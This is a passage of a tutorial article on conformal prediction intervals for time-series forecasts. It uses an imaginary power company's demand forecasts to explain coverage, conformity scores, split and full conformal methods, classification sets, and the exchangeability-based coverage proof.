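# Conformal prediction for forecasts: conformity scores, exchangeability and the cost of union bounds over time

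## Forecasts, prediction intervals and coverage

Conformal prediction uses a forecaster's past errors to build a range that contains the next outcome with a chosen probability. It works with any forecaster, from a rule of thumb to a neural network, and assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution. It does assume that the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, and data collected over time usually violate this assumption.

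Take a power company that decides each evening how much generating capacity to line up for the next day. Its software predicts that tomorrow's demand will peak at 3,200 megawatts (MW). Demand will almost certainly not come to exactly 3,200, and the number alone gives the company no way to decide between 50 MW of reserve and 500. The company wants a range that holds nine times in ten. (The company is imaginary, and so are its figures.)

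### Point forecasts, intervals and quantiles

A point forecast is a single predicted value, such as 3,200 MW. A prediction interval is a pair of limits between which the future value should fall with a stated probability, such as 3,035 to 3,365 MW with probability 90%. Chris Chatfield's *Prediction Intervals* (1998) describes a sales manager who asks for one target figure because a range is awkward to work with. The manager still faces the uncertainty, since too much stock is expensive to hold and too little loses sales.

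Coverage is the probability that the interval contains the outcome. Forecasters usually fix the accepted probability of a miss, the miscoverage level α, and ask for coverage of at least 1 − α. With Y for the outcome and C for the interval, the requirement is

P(Y ∈ C) ≥ 1 − α,

and the power company has chosen α = 0.1. The probability belongs to the recipe that produces the intervals. The company applies the same recipe every evening, and 90% coverage means that each evening's interval has a 90% chance, before the fact, of containing the next day's peak. Coverage is easy to get if width doesn't matter: an interval from zero to a million megawatts would never miss. So a useful method has to reach its target coverage with intervals narrow enough to act on.

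Most methods for building intervals use quantiles. The 0.9 quantile of an uncertain quantity is the value that it falls at or below with probability 0.9. For a list of numbers, it is the smallest entry with at least 90% of the list at or below it. If the company's last ten forecasts missed by 12, 25, 31, 48, 60, 77, 85, 110, 140 and 190 MW, the 0.9 quantile of the misses is the ninth smallest, 140 MW. In practice, the company has to estimate the quantiles of tomorrow's demand. If it knew the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles, it could report them as its limits, because demand would fall between them 90% of the time.

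The horizon H is the number of future steps that one forecast covers, so an hourly forecast for all of tomorrow has H = 24. Chatfield noted that errors grow further ahead for nearly all methods, because the error at each step adds to those before it. An interval for next Tuesday should therefore normally be wider than one for tomorrow.

### Confidence intervals and credible intervals

People often confuse a prediction interval with a confidence interval, which concerns a fixed but unknown quantity. One such quantity is the bias of the company's software, its average error over a very long run. If the company has 400 independent past errors with a standard deviation of 100 MW, its estimate of the bias has a standard error of 100/√400 = 5 MW, and a 90% confidence interval reaches about 8 MW either side of the estimate. Tomorrow's error is a new draw, with a standard deviation of about 100 MW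 however much history the company collects. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 90% prediction interval for tomorrow's error reaches about 165 MW either side of the same estimate. Four times as much data would halve the width of the confidence interval and leave the prediction interval almost unchanged.

In *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016), a post on his blog freerangestats.info, Peter Ellis listed five sources of error in a forecast. They range from the random noise in each outcome to the possibility that a model that suited the past will stop being right. A prediction interval should account for all five, whereas a confidence interval usually measures only the error in the model's estimated parameters.

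A Bayesian credible interval also gives a range for an unknown quantity, but it depends on a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the statistician believes before seeing the data. Updating the prior on the data gives an interval that contains the quantity with 90% probability, given that prior and the model. Suppose the company has only four errors from new software, and demand exceeded the forecast by 60 MW on average. An engineer who expects little bias, and whose prior is a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 50 MW, gets a 90% credible interval for the bias of −28 to 88 MW. A colleague with a nearly flat prior gets −22 to 142 MW from the same four errors. Both intervals are correct given their priors. Bayesian forecasters can build an interval for tomorrow's demand in the same way, and it also depends on the prior, though less and less as data accumulate.

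### Why intervals from a model are often too narrow

The textbook prediction interval is the point forecast plus or minus z times the standard deviation of the forecast error, where z is the 1 − α/2 quantile of the standard normal distribution. For 90% coverage, z is 1.645. With a standard deviation of 100 MW, this gives 3,200 ± 164.5 MW, the interval of 3,035 to 3,365 MW quoted above.

The calculation is right if tomorrow's error comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 100 MW. But if a new factory opens and the forecasts start to run 100 MW low, the same interval covers demand only 74% of the time, even though the spread of the errors hasn't changed.

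The estimated standard deviation is often too small, because forecasters tend to measure it on the data they used to fit the model. Chatfield reported neural networks that he and Julian Faraway had fitted to the airline data, a much-used series. The standard deviation of the networks' one-step errors was typically about twice as large on held-out data as on the fitting data. The ratio was larger for the more complicated networks, which fitted the past better but forecast worse. If the true standard deviation is twice the assumed one and the other assumptions hold, a nominal 90% interval has 59% coverage.

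Getting the shape of the error distribution wrong has less predictable effects. Suppose the company is right about the standard deviation of its errors, but the errors have heavy tails, so that most days are ordinary and a few bring very large errors. For one common heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), the nominal 90% interval covers 93% of outcomes, but the nominal 99% interval misses 2.1% of the time, about twice as often as intended. A planner who worries about rare shortages would care much more about the second figure. Normality also matters more for a prediction interval than for a confidence interval. The course notes in the University of Texas at Austin's *Using Statistics* explain that estimates of an average benefit from the central limit theorem, by which averages of many errors are nearly normal even when the single errors are not, whereas a prediction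 interval has to contain a single outcome.

A wrong model can also produce intervals that are too wide. Chatfield warned against a popular shortcut that multiplies the one-step error variance by the number of steps ahead, whatever the forecasting method. The shortcut is correct for a random walk, a series whose next value is its last value plus noise. Under exponential smoothing, where each forecast is a weighted average of the latest observation and the previous forecast, the variance grows more slowly. With a weight of 0.3 on the latest observation, the interval for seven days ahead should be 1.24 times as wide as the interval for tomorrow, but the shortcut makes it 2.65 times as wide.

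In practice, though, intervals with the wrong coverage are usually too narrow. In *Prediction intervals too narrow*, a post on R-bloggers, the forecasting researcher Rob Hyndman reported that nominal 95% intervals from exponential smoothing models covered only 71% to 87% of held-out outcomes. He attributed this to the formulas, which usually account for random noise but not for uncertainty in the parameters, the choice of model or whether the process will continue as before. Chatfield's review added that models with outside inputs, such as the weather in electricity forecasting, are also subject to errors in the forecasts of those inputs.

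Uncertainty about the choice of model can be larger than all the uncertainty that the formula for a prediction interval includes. Chatfield described a study in which the statistician David Draper assessed ten econometric models of the oil price, built on data up to 1980, by their forecasts for 1990. The forecasts often differed widely, and none of the ten intervals contained the actual price. Only about 20% of the overall predictive variance came from uncertainty about the future under the selected model, and analysts normally consider only that part.

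Forecasters can widen their intervals by hand, but Chatfield observed that a realistic 95% interval may then be too wide to be of much practical use. They can also base the margin on the size of past errors instead of deriving it from a model. In 1971 Williams and Goodman fitted a forecasting method to the first part of a series of business telephone lines in service, then forecast the second part, refitting after each new observation and recording the errors. The errors looked more like a skewed gamma distribution than a normal one, so Williams and Goodman took their interval limits directly from the observed errors, with promising results. Few forecasters adopted this approach, presumably because it required too much computing for the time.

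### What conformal prediction adds

Conformal prediction also uses errors on cases that the forecaster did not train on, and adds a proof of coverage. In its simplest form it ranks the past errors and takes the one near the 90% mark as the margin, with a small correction for the number of cases. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that if the data are exchangeable, which means roughly that their order carries no information, the resulting interval contains the next outcome with probability at least 1 − α. This holds for any forecaster, any distribution of errors and any number of past cases. A poor forecaster gets wide intervals, possibly infinite ones, but keeps its coverage. A company can build conformal intervals on top of a model it already has. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer explain on the website of their book on the subject that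 a conformal interval built on Bayesian ridge regression (a linear regression with a prior on its coefficients) stays valid when the model's assumptions fail, provided that the data are independent draws from one distribution.

Conformal prediction was developed at Royal Holloway, University of London. Vladimir Vovk had studied in Moscow under Andrei Kolmogorov, working on what it means for a finite sequence to look random. In *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, Vovk (2025) recalls that discussions with Alexander Gammerman and Vladimir Vapnik in the summer of 1996 led to the method. Vapnik was then developing support vector machines, which separate two classes with a boundary that depends on a few hard-to-classify training points, called support vectors.

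*Learning by Transduction* (1998) uses support vectors to attach a confidence to each prediction. The procedure adds the new case to the training data under the label that the classifier rejected, then refits the support vector machine. If the new case becomes a support vector, and support vectors make up 5% of the points, the original prediction gets a confidence of 95%. A case drawn like all the others would rarely be among so few points, so the rejected label is probably wrong. The paper reports a test on handwritten 2s and 7s from US postal data, with 800 training examples and 100 test cases. A classifier designed to maximise confidence made five errors, and a plain support vector machine made one. The paper therefore keeps the plain machine's predictions and uses the new method only to measure how far to trust each one.

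That paper covered only two-class classification, and its method gave every data point a score of 1 or 0. Vovk dates conformal prediction proper to a paper that he, Gammerman and Craig Saunders published in 1999. The early versions were slow because they refitted the forecaster for each new case and each candidate outcome. In 2002 Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the split version, which fits the forecaster once on one part of the data and measures its errors on another. This made the method practical for models that take long to train. The first book on the subject, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* by Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer, came out in 2005 and had a second edition in 2022.

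Wider adoption took longer. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a 2018 paper by Jing Lei and four co-authors as the seminal one in the recent statistical literature. Machine-learning practitioners have usually started with Angelopoulos and Bates's tutorial, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021).

### Two questions that time raises

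A forecaster first has to ask whether the past resembles the future. The power company may set its margin using errors from a long mild autumn and then face a cold snap, when its errors are larger and one bad day tends to follow another. Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting*, treat such dependence between neighbouring days separately from a lasting change in the data. Their example of a lasting change is a website whose traffic permanently triples after a viral video, so every margin set before the video is too small. Either dependence or a lasting change breaks exchangeability, so the proof that the interval contains the outcome nine times in ten no longer applies.

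The company also has to decide whether it needs one interval to hold or all of them. If it schedules its plant hour by hour, it relies on 24 intervals at once, and 90% coverage for each hour does not give 90% coverage for the whole day. In Chatfield's example of monthly sales, a forecaster gives a separate 95% interval for each month of the coming year, and the chance that at least one month falls outside its interval is well above 5%. The standard remedy, the union bound, divides the accepted risk among the intervals, so each has to be wider than it would be on its own.

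## Conformity scores and the interval they produce

The power company needs an interval for a single outcome before it can plan for a cold snap or for 24 hours at once. To get one with conformal prediction, it scores each past case by how badly the outcome fitted the forecast. It then keeps every possible value of tomorrow's demand whose score would not rank among the worst.

The conformity score s(x, y) measures how badly an outcome y fits the forecast. Here x is what the forecaster knows in advance, such as the weather forecast and the day of the week. Because a larger score means a worse fit, many papers call it a "nonconformity score". The simplest choice is the absolute error |y − f(x)|, where f(x) is the point forecast. The score can be computed for outcomes that have not happened, so a power company can work out tonight what score tomorrow would get if demand came to 510 MW or 900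 MW.

### Split conformal prediction

The standard version has four steps, which Angelopoulos and colleagues set out for any score:

1. Train the forecaster on one part of the past data, and settle on a score.
2. Compute the scores of the n cases in the calibration set, which the forecaster has not seen.
3. Sort these scores and take the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest. Call it q. (The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to a whole number.)
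4. For the new case, keep every outcome y whose score s(x, y) is at most q.

When the score is the absolute error, the last step keeps every outcome within q of the forecast, so the interval is f(x) ± q.

Suppose the company also supplies a small island, where it forecasts a peak of 500 MW for tomorrow. Its last 19 forecasts there missed by 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 13 MW, and then by 15, 17, 19, 22, 26 and 34 MW. For 90% coverage, the rule gives 0.9 × 20 = 18. The 18th smallest error is 26 MW, so the interval runs from 474 to 526 MW. For 95% coverage, 0.95 × 20 = 19, and the 19th smallest error is 34 MW, so the interval runs from 466 to 534 MW. For 96% coverage, 0.96 × 20 = 19.2 rounds up to 20. There is no 20th error, so the rule sets q to infinity and the interval includes every possible demand.

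The n + 1 in the formula counts tomorrow's error along with the 19 past ones. If tomorrow's error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, as exchangeability implies, it has at most a 10% chance of exceeding the 18th smallest past error. The correction matters most for small calibration sets. In the 3,200 MW example, which has ten errors, the plain 0.9 quantile is the ninth smallest, 140 MW, but the conformal margin is the tenth, 190 MW. With a thousand errors, the margin is the 901st smallest instead of the 900th.

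Rounding up also makes the method coarse when n is small. With 19 past errors, it uses the largest error for both a 91% and a 95% target, so the two intervals are the same.

### How many past errors a finite interval needs

Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, write the infinite case into the definition of q: it is the k-th smallest score if k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ is at most n, and infinity otherwise. The interval is therefore finite exactly when

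(1 − α)(n + 1) ≤ n.

(Rounding up makes no difference here, because n is a whole number.) Multiplying out gives n + 1 − α(n + 1) ≤ n, which simplifies to α(n + 1) ≥ 1, or

n ≥ 1/α − 1.

Coverage of 90% requires at least 9 past errors, 95% requires 19, 96% requires 24, 99% requires 99 and 99.9% requires 999. The requirement grows quickly when a forecaster divides a small α among many intervals.

The interval is infinite because no finite margin could guarantee 96% coverage from 19 past errors alone. Tomorrow's error has a 5% chance of being the largest of the 20, and the past errors put no limit on how large it could then be. A textbook formula would give a finite 96% interval from the same 19 errors, but only by assuming a shape for the tail of the distribution.

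A calibration set of the minimum size is still a poor one, because the margin is the largest error in the set. If the forecast for the island's worst day had missed by 60 MW instead of 34, the 95% interval would widen to 440–560 MW, while the 90% interval would not change. With 199 past errors, the 95% margin is the 190th smallest, so one extreme error hardly changes it.

### Full conformal prediction

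If the company has 200 past days and splits them in half, the forecaster learns from only 100 of them. Splitting several times and keeping the overlap of the resulting intervals doesn't help, because each of the N intervals has to be computed at the stricter level α/N to protect the overlap's coverage. Lei and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions and with enough data, the overlap is wider than the interval from one split, so they recommend a single split.

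Full conformal prediction uses all the data both to fit the forecaster and to calibrate the prediction set. A forecaster's errors on its training cases tend to be smaller than its error on a new case, so tomorrow's case is added to the training data to make the scores comparable. Since tomorrow's outcome is unknown, the method tries every candidate value in turn. It adds the candidate to the data, refits the forecaster, and computes the scores of all n + 1 cases. The candidate stays in the prediction set if its score is among the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ smallest.

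Suppose a simple forecaster predicts the average of the peaks in its data, and the four past peaks are 480, 490, 500 and 530 MW. For 80% coverage, a candidate for the next peak can have any of the four smallest errors out of five, so it is excluded only if its error is the largest.

- A candidate of 520 MW moves the average to 504. The errors on the four past days become 24, 14, 4 and 26, and the candidate's own error is 16, so 520 stays.
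- A candidate of 540 MW moves the average to 508. The past errors become 28, 18, 8 and 22, and the candidate's own error of 32 is the largest, so 540 goes.

The interval contains the candidates from 450 to about 533 MW. It extends further below 500 MW than above it because a low candidate lowers the average, which increases the error on the 530 MW day, so the candidate's own error can be larger without excluding it.

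An average takes almost no time to refit, but most forecasting models take longer. If the company's software needs ten minutes to train, full conformal prediction would need more than 33 hours to try every whole megawatt from 400 to 600, and the interval for tomorrow would not be ready in time. Lei and colleagues compared the full and split versions in a simulation with 500 cases and 490 input variables, using ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients). The full version took about 167 seconds and gave intervals with an average width of 3.348, while the split version took 0.155 seconds and gave an average width of 3.38. In two harder versions of the simulation, the split intervals were slightly narrower.

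The extra computing helps more when data are scarce. With 100 cases, 10 variables and ordinary linear regression, the full intervals were 8% narrower than the split ones, and 17% narrower when the noise was heavy-tailed and uneven. With 500 cases and 490 variables, the split version could not use ordinary linear regression, because it fits the model on half the data, and 250 cases cannot determine 490 coefficients.

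*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) notes that shortcuts exist for a few forecasters, among them least squares and the lasso (a regression that drops unhelpful variables). It also describes a compromise called the jackknife+, which fits n models, each leaving out one case. Full conformal prediction also requires the fitting procedure to treat all cases alike, which rules out a forecaster that gives last week more weight than last year. The split version allows any forecaster, as long as training ends before calibration begins.

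### Why a useless score still gives valid intervals

None of the four steps in the split version requires a good forecast. Suppose the island's software breaks and predicts zero every day, so that its error always equals the day's peak demand. If the 18th smallest of the last 19 peaks was 540 MW, the 90% interval runs from −540 to 540 MW. This interval will contain tomorrow's peak nine times in ten, but it is too wide to be of much use to the operator.

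*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* gives the extreme case, a score of pure random noise. Every outcome gets a random number between 0 and 1, whatever the forecast was. The 18th smallest of 19 such numbers is 0.9 on average, so the method keeps about 90% of all possible outcomes, scattered at random over the whole range. The true outcome also gets a random number, so it is kept nine times in ten.

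Coverage holds even with a bad score because the method uses only the ranking of the scores. It computes the threshold q from the same score it applies to the new case, so if a bad score is large for tomorrow, it was generally large for the past cases too, and q is also large. The guarantee does require choosing the score without looking at the calibration outcomes. If the company tried ten scores on its 19 calibration days and kept the one with the narrowest interval, the 19 values of that score would tend to be smaller than tomorrow's, and the guarantee would fail.

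The choice of score doesn't affect average coverage, but it determines how wide the intervals are and which cases get the wide ones. Lei and colleagues compared several kinds of forecaster in simulations, from the lasso to random forests (averages of many decision trees). Coverage stayed almost exactly at 90% even when every forecaster did badly, while the widths closely followed the forecast errors. Vovk and colleagues write in a lecture abstract on their site that validity is automatic and the remaining goal is efficiency, meaning predictions as precise as the data allow.

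### Three scores on the same data

Using the absolute error as the conformity score gives every interval the same width. On the island, the margin is 26 MW both on a calm spring day and in a storm, although storms make demand much harder to forecast. The interval is therefore wider than it needs to be on the calm day and too narrow in the storm, even if coverage averages 90%.

A second score divides the error by an estimate of how large errors tend to be in cases like this one:

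s(x, y) = |y − f(x)| / σ(x),

where a second model, trained on the same data as the forecaster, supplies the spread σ(x). The interval is then f(x) ± qσ(x). Suppose the model puts the typical error at 5 MW on a calm day and 20 MW in a storm, and the 18th smallest of the 19 scaled errors is 2.2. A forecast of 500 MW then gets 489 to 511 MW on the calm day and 456 to 544 MW in the storm.

Lei and colleagues tested dividing the score by an estimated spread on simulated data whose noise grew steadily across the range. The average interval width fell from 1.247 to 1.105, and coverage was close to 90% with and without the division. When the noise is constant, dividing by an estimated spread usually makes the intervals somewhat wider, because the estimate adds error.

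Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019) explain in *Conformalized Quantile Regression* that the estimate of spread can be unreliable because the second model learns from the forecaster's errors on the forecaster's training data. A large neural network can push those errors almost to zero, which makes them a poor guide to where new errors will be large. Calibration restores the average coverage by increasing q, but the interval widths no longer follow the difficulty of each case. A small estimated spread also makes the ratio of error to spread very large, so practitioners often add a constant to the denominator.

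Romano and colleagues proposed a third score that does without a point forecast. It starts from quantile regression, which trains a model to predict a chosen quantile of the outcome by penalising misses on the two sides unequally. For the 0.95 quantile, each megawatt by which demand exceeds the prediction costs 0.95, and each megawatt by which it falls short costs 0.05. The cheapest prediction is then one that demand exceeds only 5% of the time. Two such models, for the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles, give a rough 90% interval from lo(x) to hi(x), which may be too narrow or too wide. The score measures how far the outcome lies outside it:

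s(x, y) = max{lo(x) − y, y − hi(x)}.

If the models give 480 to 515 MW for a day on which demand reaches 520 MW, the score is 5. If demand reaches 505 MW, it is 10 MW inside the nearer limit, and the score is −10. Because scores can be negative, calibration can narrow the interval as well as widen it. The final interval runs from lo(x) − q to hi(x) + q, so with q = 4 the company would widen 480–515 MW to 476–519 MW, and with q = −3 it would narrow it to 483–512 MW.

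Romano and colleagues ran all three scores on simulated data with uneven noise and some outliers, using random forests each time. At a 90% target, the average width was 2.91 for the absolute error, 2.86 for the scaled error and 1.99 for the quantile score. They then repeated the comparison on eleven public datasets, with 20 random divisions of each into training and test data. Widths are in units of the average size of the outcome:

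| Score | Average width, random forest | Average width, neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 2.24 | 2.16 |
| Error divided by estimated spread | 1.82 | 1.81 |
| Quantile regression | 1.41 | 1.40 |

Coverage was between 89.9% and 90.4% in all six combinations, as the theory predicts. The quantile score gave the shortest intervals on ten of the eleven datasets. Some of this advantage may come from extra tuning, since Romano and colleagues adjusted the forests' quantile levels to shorten the intervals, and this adjustment doesn't apply to the other scores. Without the conformal step, the neural network's quantile intervals covered only 88.5% of outcomes, while the forest's covered 92.6% and were far wider than necessary.

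In *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, Sesia and Candès (2019) found that the score typically gave narrower intervals than another score based on quantile regression. *Calibrated Conformal Prediction Intervals for Microphysical Process Rates* (2026) adopts it to avoid the fixed-width intervals that the absolute error produces.

The quantile score guarantees the total miss rate, but not how the misses divide between the two sides of the interval. This matters to a power company because demand above the interval can cause a blackout, while demand below it only wastes fuel. Romano and colleagues also give a version that calibrates the two limits separately, each with its own share of α. This guarantees the miss rate on each side, but in their tests it raised the average width of the neural network's intervals from 1.40 to 1.58.

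### Sets for yes/no events

Conformal prediction can also handle outcomes that are not numbers. Suppose the company has to start a reserve plant on the island if demand will exceed 520 MW, so it needs a yes-or-no forecast. A model gives "yes" a probability p. A common score is one minus the probability the model gave the actual answer, so "yes" scores 1 − p and "no" scores p. Calibration supplies the threshold q as before, and the prediction set includes each answer whose score is at most q. The set can contain one answer, both or neither.

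With q = 0.7, "yes" stays in the set if p is at least 0.3 and "no" stays if p is at most 0.7, so any p from 0.3 to 0.7 gives both answers. With q = 0.4, "yes" stays if p is at least 0.6 and "no" stays if p is at most 0.4, so any p between 0.4 and 0.6 gives an empty set. With this score, a threshold above one half produces some double sets and no empty ones, and a threshold below one half produces some empty sets and no double ones.

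Which of these happens depends on whether the model's accuracy is above or below the target coverage. The model's likelier answer is right whenever the true answer scores below 0.5. If it is right on 95% of calibration days and the company asks for only 90% coverage, q falls below 0.5 and some sets are empty, which lowers coverage toward 90%. A model that is right 80% of the time needs some sets with both answers to reach 90%. *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) reports an example with empty sets, on breast cancer data. Almost 19% of the sets were empty, none contained both answers, and very few of the single answers were wrong.

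*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) interprets the two uninformative results differently, treating a double set as ambiguity (a case that could go either way) and an empty set as novelty (a case unlike anything in the data). This interpretation fits a score that measures distance from past cases. It fits the one-minus-probability score less well, because with that score an empty set appears when p is close to one half, which is also an ambiguous case.

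Another common score adds up the probabilities of the answers from the most likely down to the true one, and its sets always include the most likely answer. *Another Fit Bites the Dust* (2025), a study of classifiers in particle physics, notes that these sets are therefore never empty. However, their coverage exceeds the target whenever the model's most likely answer is correct more often than the target rate.

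The 90% guarantee covers all the sets together, and someone who acts only on the single answers faces a different error rate. A double set is always right and an empty one always wrong, so the remaining misses all fall on the single answers. If E is the share of empty sets and S the share of single answers, the single answers are wrong at a rate of

(α − E) / S.

With α = 0.1, if no sets are empty and 30% contain both labels, the error rate among single-label sets is 0.1/0.7, or about 14%. If 5% are empty and none contain both labels, it is 0.05/0.95, or about 5%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues point out that the formula is only approximate in split conformal prediction, because the miss rate depends on the particular calibration set, and that earlier papers had not allowed for this. When every miss is an empty set, all single-label predictions are correct. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*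 (2018) uses this to infer that if 20% of the sets are empty at α = 0.2, most of the other predictions are probably correct.

Krstajic (2020), in *A critical assessment of conformal prediction methods applied in binary classification settings*, objects that coverage says little about usefulness here. He lists four sets of results that all have 86% coverage. The last column follows from his figures:

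| Both answers | One answer, right | One answer, wrong | No answer | Share of single answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 0% | 0% | 14% | no single answers |
| 50% | 36% | 10% | 4% | 22% |
| 15% | 71% | 2% | 12% | 3% |
| 0% | 86% | 14% | 0% | 14% |

The first would be useless to the power company, and the third would be very useful. Krstajic accepts the theory but objects to drug-discovery papers that count a double set as a correct classification, though nobody can act on it as one. Papers can fix this by reporting the share of single answers and their error rate alongside the coverage.

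A forecaster can also avoid fixing α in advance by giving each possible answer a p-value, the share of the n + 1 scores (the n past scores and the answer's own) that are at least as large as the answer's score. The prediction set at level α consists of the answers whose p-values exceed α. For numbers this is the same rule as before. A peak of 520 MW on the island would be an error of 20 MW. Three of the 19 past errors are larger, so the p-value is 4/20 = 0.2 and 520 belongs to the 90% interval. For a yes/no event, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues define the confidence of a prediction as one minus the smallest α that leaves a single answer, and its credibility as the smallest α that leaves none. If "yes" has a p-value of 0.35 and "no" has 0.05, the prediction is "yes" with confidence 95% and credibility 35%. If the p-value of "yes" is only 0.1, the confidence is still 95%, but the credibility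 drops to 10%, which means that even the better answer fits the past badly.

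## Exchangeability and why it makes the guarantee hold

On the island, the rule took the 18th smallest of 19 past errors because tomorrow's error was equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. Exchangeability makes those places equally likely, and it is the only assumption about the data that the proof needs.

### Same probability in every order

Random variables Z₁, …, Zₘ are exchangeable if their joint probability distribution is the same in every order. For three variables this means, for example, that

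P(Z₁ = a, Z₂ = b, Z₃ = c) = P(Z₁ = c, Z₂ = a, Z₃ = b),

and that the same holds for all the other reorderings and all values a, b and c. An infinite sequence is exchangeable if each of its finite beginnings is.

Most statistical methods assume more than exchangeability. They take the data to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), which means that every case comes from the same distribution and no case carries information about another. The probability of seeing a, b and c is then p(a) × p(b) × p(c), which is the same in any order, so i.i.d. data are always exchangeable. Exchangeable data are not always i.i.d., because the variables all have the same distribution but can depend on one another.

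The mathematician George Pólya's urn is the classic example. It starts with one black and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and draws again. Three draws can produce two blacks and a white in three orders:

- black, black, white: 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12
- black, white, black: 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12
- white, black, black: 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12

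The denominators are 2, 3 and 4 in every order, because the urn gains one ball per draw. The numerators are 1 and 2 for the two blacks and 1 for the white, whatever the order, so every order has the same probability. The same reasoning works for any number of draws, so the draws are exchangeable. They are not independent, because a black first draw raises the chance of a black second draw from 1/2 to 2/3.

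Draws without replacement are also exchangeable, though they are negatively dependent. If a box holds one black and one white ball and the first draw is black, the second must be white, but the orders black-white and white-black each have probability 1/2.

By de Finetti's theorem, every infinite exchangeable sequence is equivalent to choosing a distribution at random and then drawing independently from it. Drawing from Pólya's urn, for instance, is equivalent to tossing a coin whose chance p of landing black is chosen once, uniformly between 0 and 1. Averaging p²(1 − p) over all values of p gives 1/12 again. Vovk therefore regards exchangeability and independent draws from an unknown distribution as the same assumption for infinite sequences, but not for finite ones. No random choice of coin reproduces the two-ball box, because any coin can land on the same colour twice.

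Conformal prediction needs only exchangeability, and the stronger assumption of i.i.d. data would not help much. Vovk reviews a result by Ilia Nouretdinov, Vladimir V'yugin and Alexander Gammerman implying that any method that builds valid prediction sets for i.i.d. data can be turned into a conformal one with little loss of precision.

### The coverage proof

Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the scores of the calibration cases, and let Sₙ₊₁ be the score of the new case with its true outcome. We can't compute Sₙ₊₁ until we know that outcome, but the proof only requires that it exist. Let k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, so that q is the k-th smallest calibration score. If k > n, the interval is infinite and always contains the outcome, so assume k ≤ n. Assume also that no two scores are equal.

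1. The interval contains the outcome exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q. This follows from how the rule builds the interval and needs no assumption.
2. The n + 1 scores are exchangeable. The cases are exchangeable by assumption, and one fixed function turns each case into its score, so reordering the cases only reorders the scores.
3. The new score is equally likely to hold each rank from 1 to n + 1. Exactly one score holds any given rank, and exchangeability gives all n + 1 scores the same chance of being that one. The chances add up to 1, so each is 1/(n + 1).
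4. Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q exactly when the new score ranks k-th or lower among all n + 1. If it lies below q, at most k − 1 calibration scores are smaller. If it lies above q, at least k are.
5. The coverage is therefore k/(n + 1). Since k is at least (1 − α)(n + 1), the coverage is at least 1 − α.

With the island's 19 errors and a 90% target, k is 18 and coverage is 18/20, or exactly 90%. The 3,200 MW example has ten errors, so the plain 0.9 quantile would cover only 9/11 of outcomes, or 82%, while the conformal margin covers 10/11, or 91%.

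Barber and colleagues give a short proof that holds even when scores tie, as they can when the company rounds its errors to the nearest 10 MW. They call a case "strange" if its score exceeds the k-th smallest of all n + 1 scores. Whatever the scores are, at most n + 1 − k cases can be strange, and this is at most α(n + 1). The interval misses exactly when the new case is strange. Exchangeability gives every case the same chance of being strange, so the interval misses with probability at most α.

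A permutation test checks whether data are exchangeable by comparing a statistic computed on the data in their actual order with the same statistic in every other order. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the conformal prediction set contains exactly the outcomes that such a test would not reject as outliers at level α.

### How far coverage can exceed the target

Without ties, the same steps also limit coverage from above. Rounding up adds less than one, so k is smaller than (1 − α)(n + 1) + 1. Dividing by n + 1 gives

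1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C) < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

With 19 errors and a 91% target, k is 19, so the interval has 95% coverage, just under the limit of 96%. With a thousand errors and a 90% target, coverage is 901/1001, or 90.01%, so a company with a long record gets almost exactly the coverage it chose.

Ties between scores can push coverage higher. Suppose a forecast of the number of power stations that fail each day is exactly right on 95% of days. The score on each of those days is zero, and since no margin can be smaller than zero, a 90% interval covers at least 95% of outcomes. The general upper limit on coverage found by Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore adds the probability that the new score equals one of the others.

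### What the proof requires of the forecaster

Step 2 relies on split conformal prediction's separation of training from calibration data, because it applies one fixed function to all n + 1 cases.

Suppose the company calibrates on its training days instead, and its software is flexible enough to reproduce every one of them. All 19 errors are zero, so q is zero and the interval shrinks to a single value, which tomorrow's demand will almost certainly miss. Coverage is close to 0% even if the days are i.i.d. The software was fitted to the 19 calibration days but not to tomorrow, so the scores are not exchangeable even though the data are.

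Angelopoulos and colleagues state the exact condition, which is that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable given the training data. This holds if those cases are exchangeable with each other and independent of the training data, or if the whole dataset is exchangeable. The training data don't have to resemble the calibration cases or the new case. The company could train on the mainland and calibrate on the island, and the island's intervals would keep their coverage.

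Full conformal prediction fits the forecaster to the calibration cases and the new case together, and refits it for each candidate value of the new outcome. The proof concerns only the refit that uses the true outcome. The other refits affect how wide the set is, but not whether it contains the truth. In the refit with the true outcome, the scores of all n + 1 cases are exchangeable if the fitting rule ignores the order of the cases.

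Coverage can miss its target when the fitting rule depends on the order of the cases. In an extreme example, a rule that memorises every case except the last gives the past cases zero error and the new case a nonzero error, so the true outcome never enters the set. A weighted average has a milder effect. If it gives recent days more weight, it lies closer to the newest case, whose error then tends to rank too low, and coverage rises above the target. Giving older days more weight has the opposite effect, and coverage falls short.

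### Shuffled records

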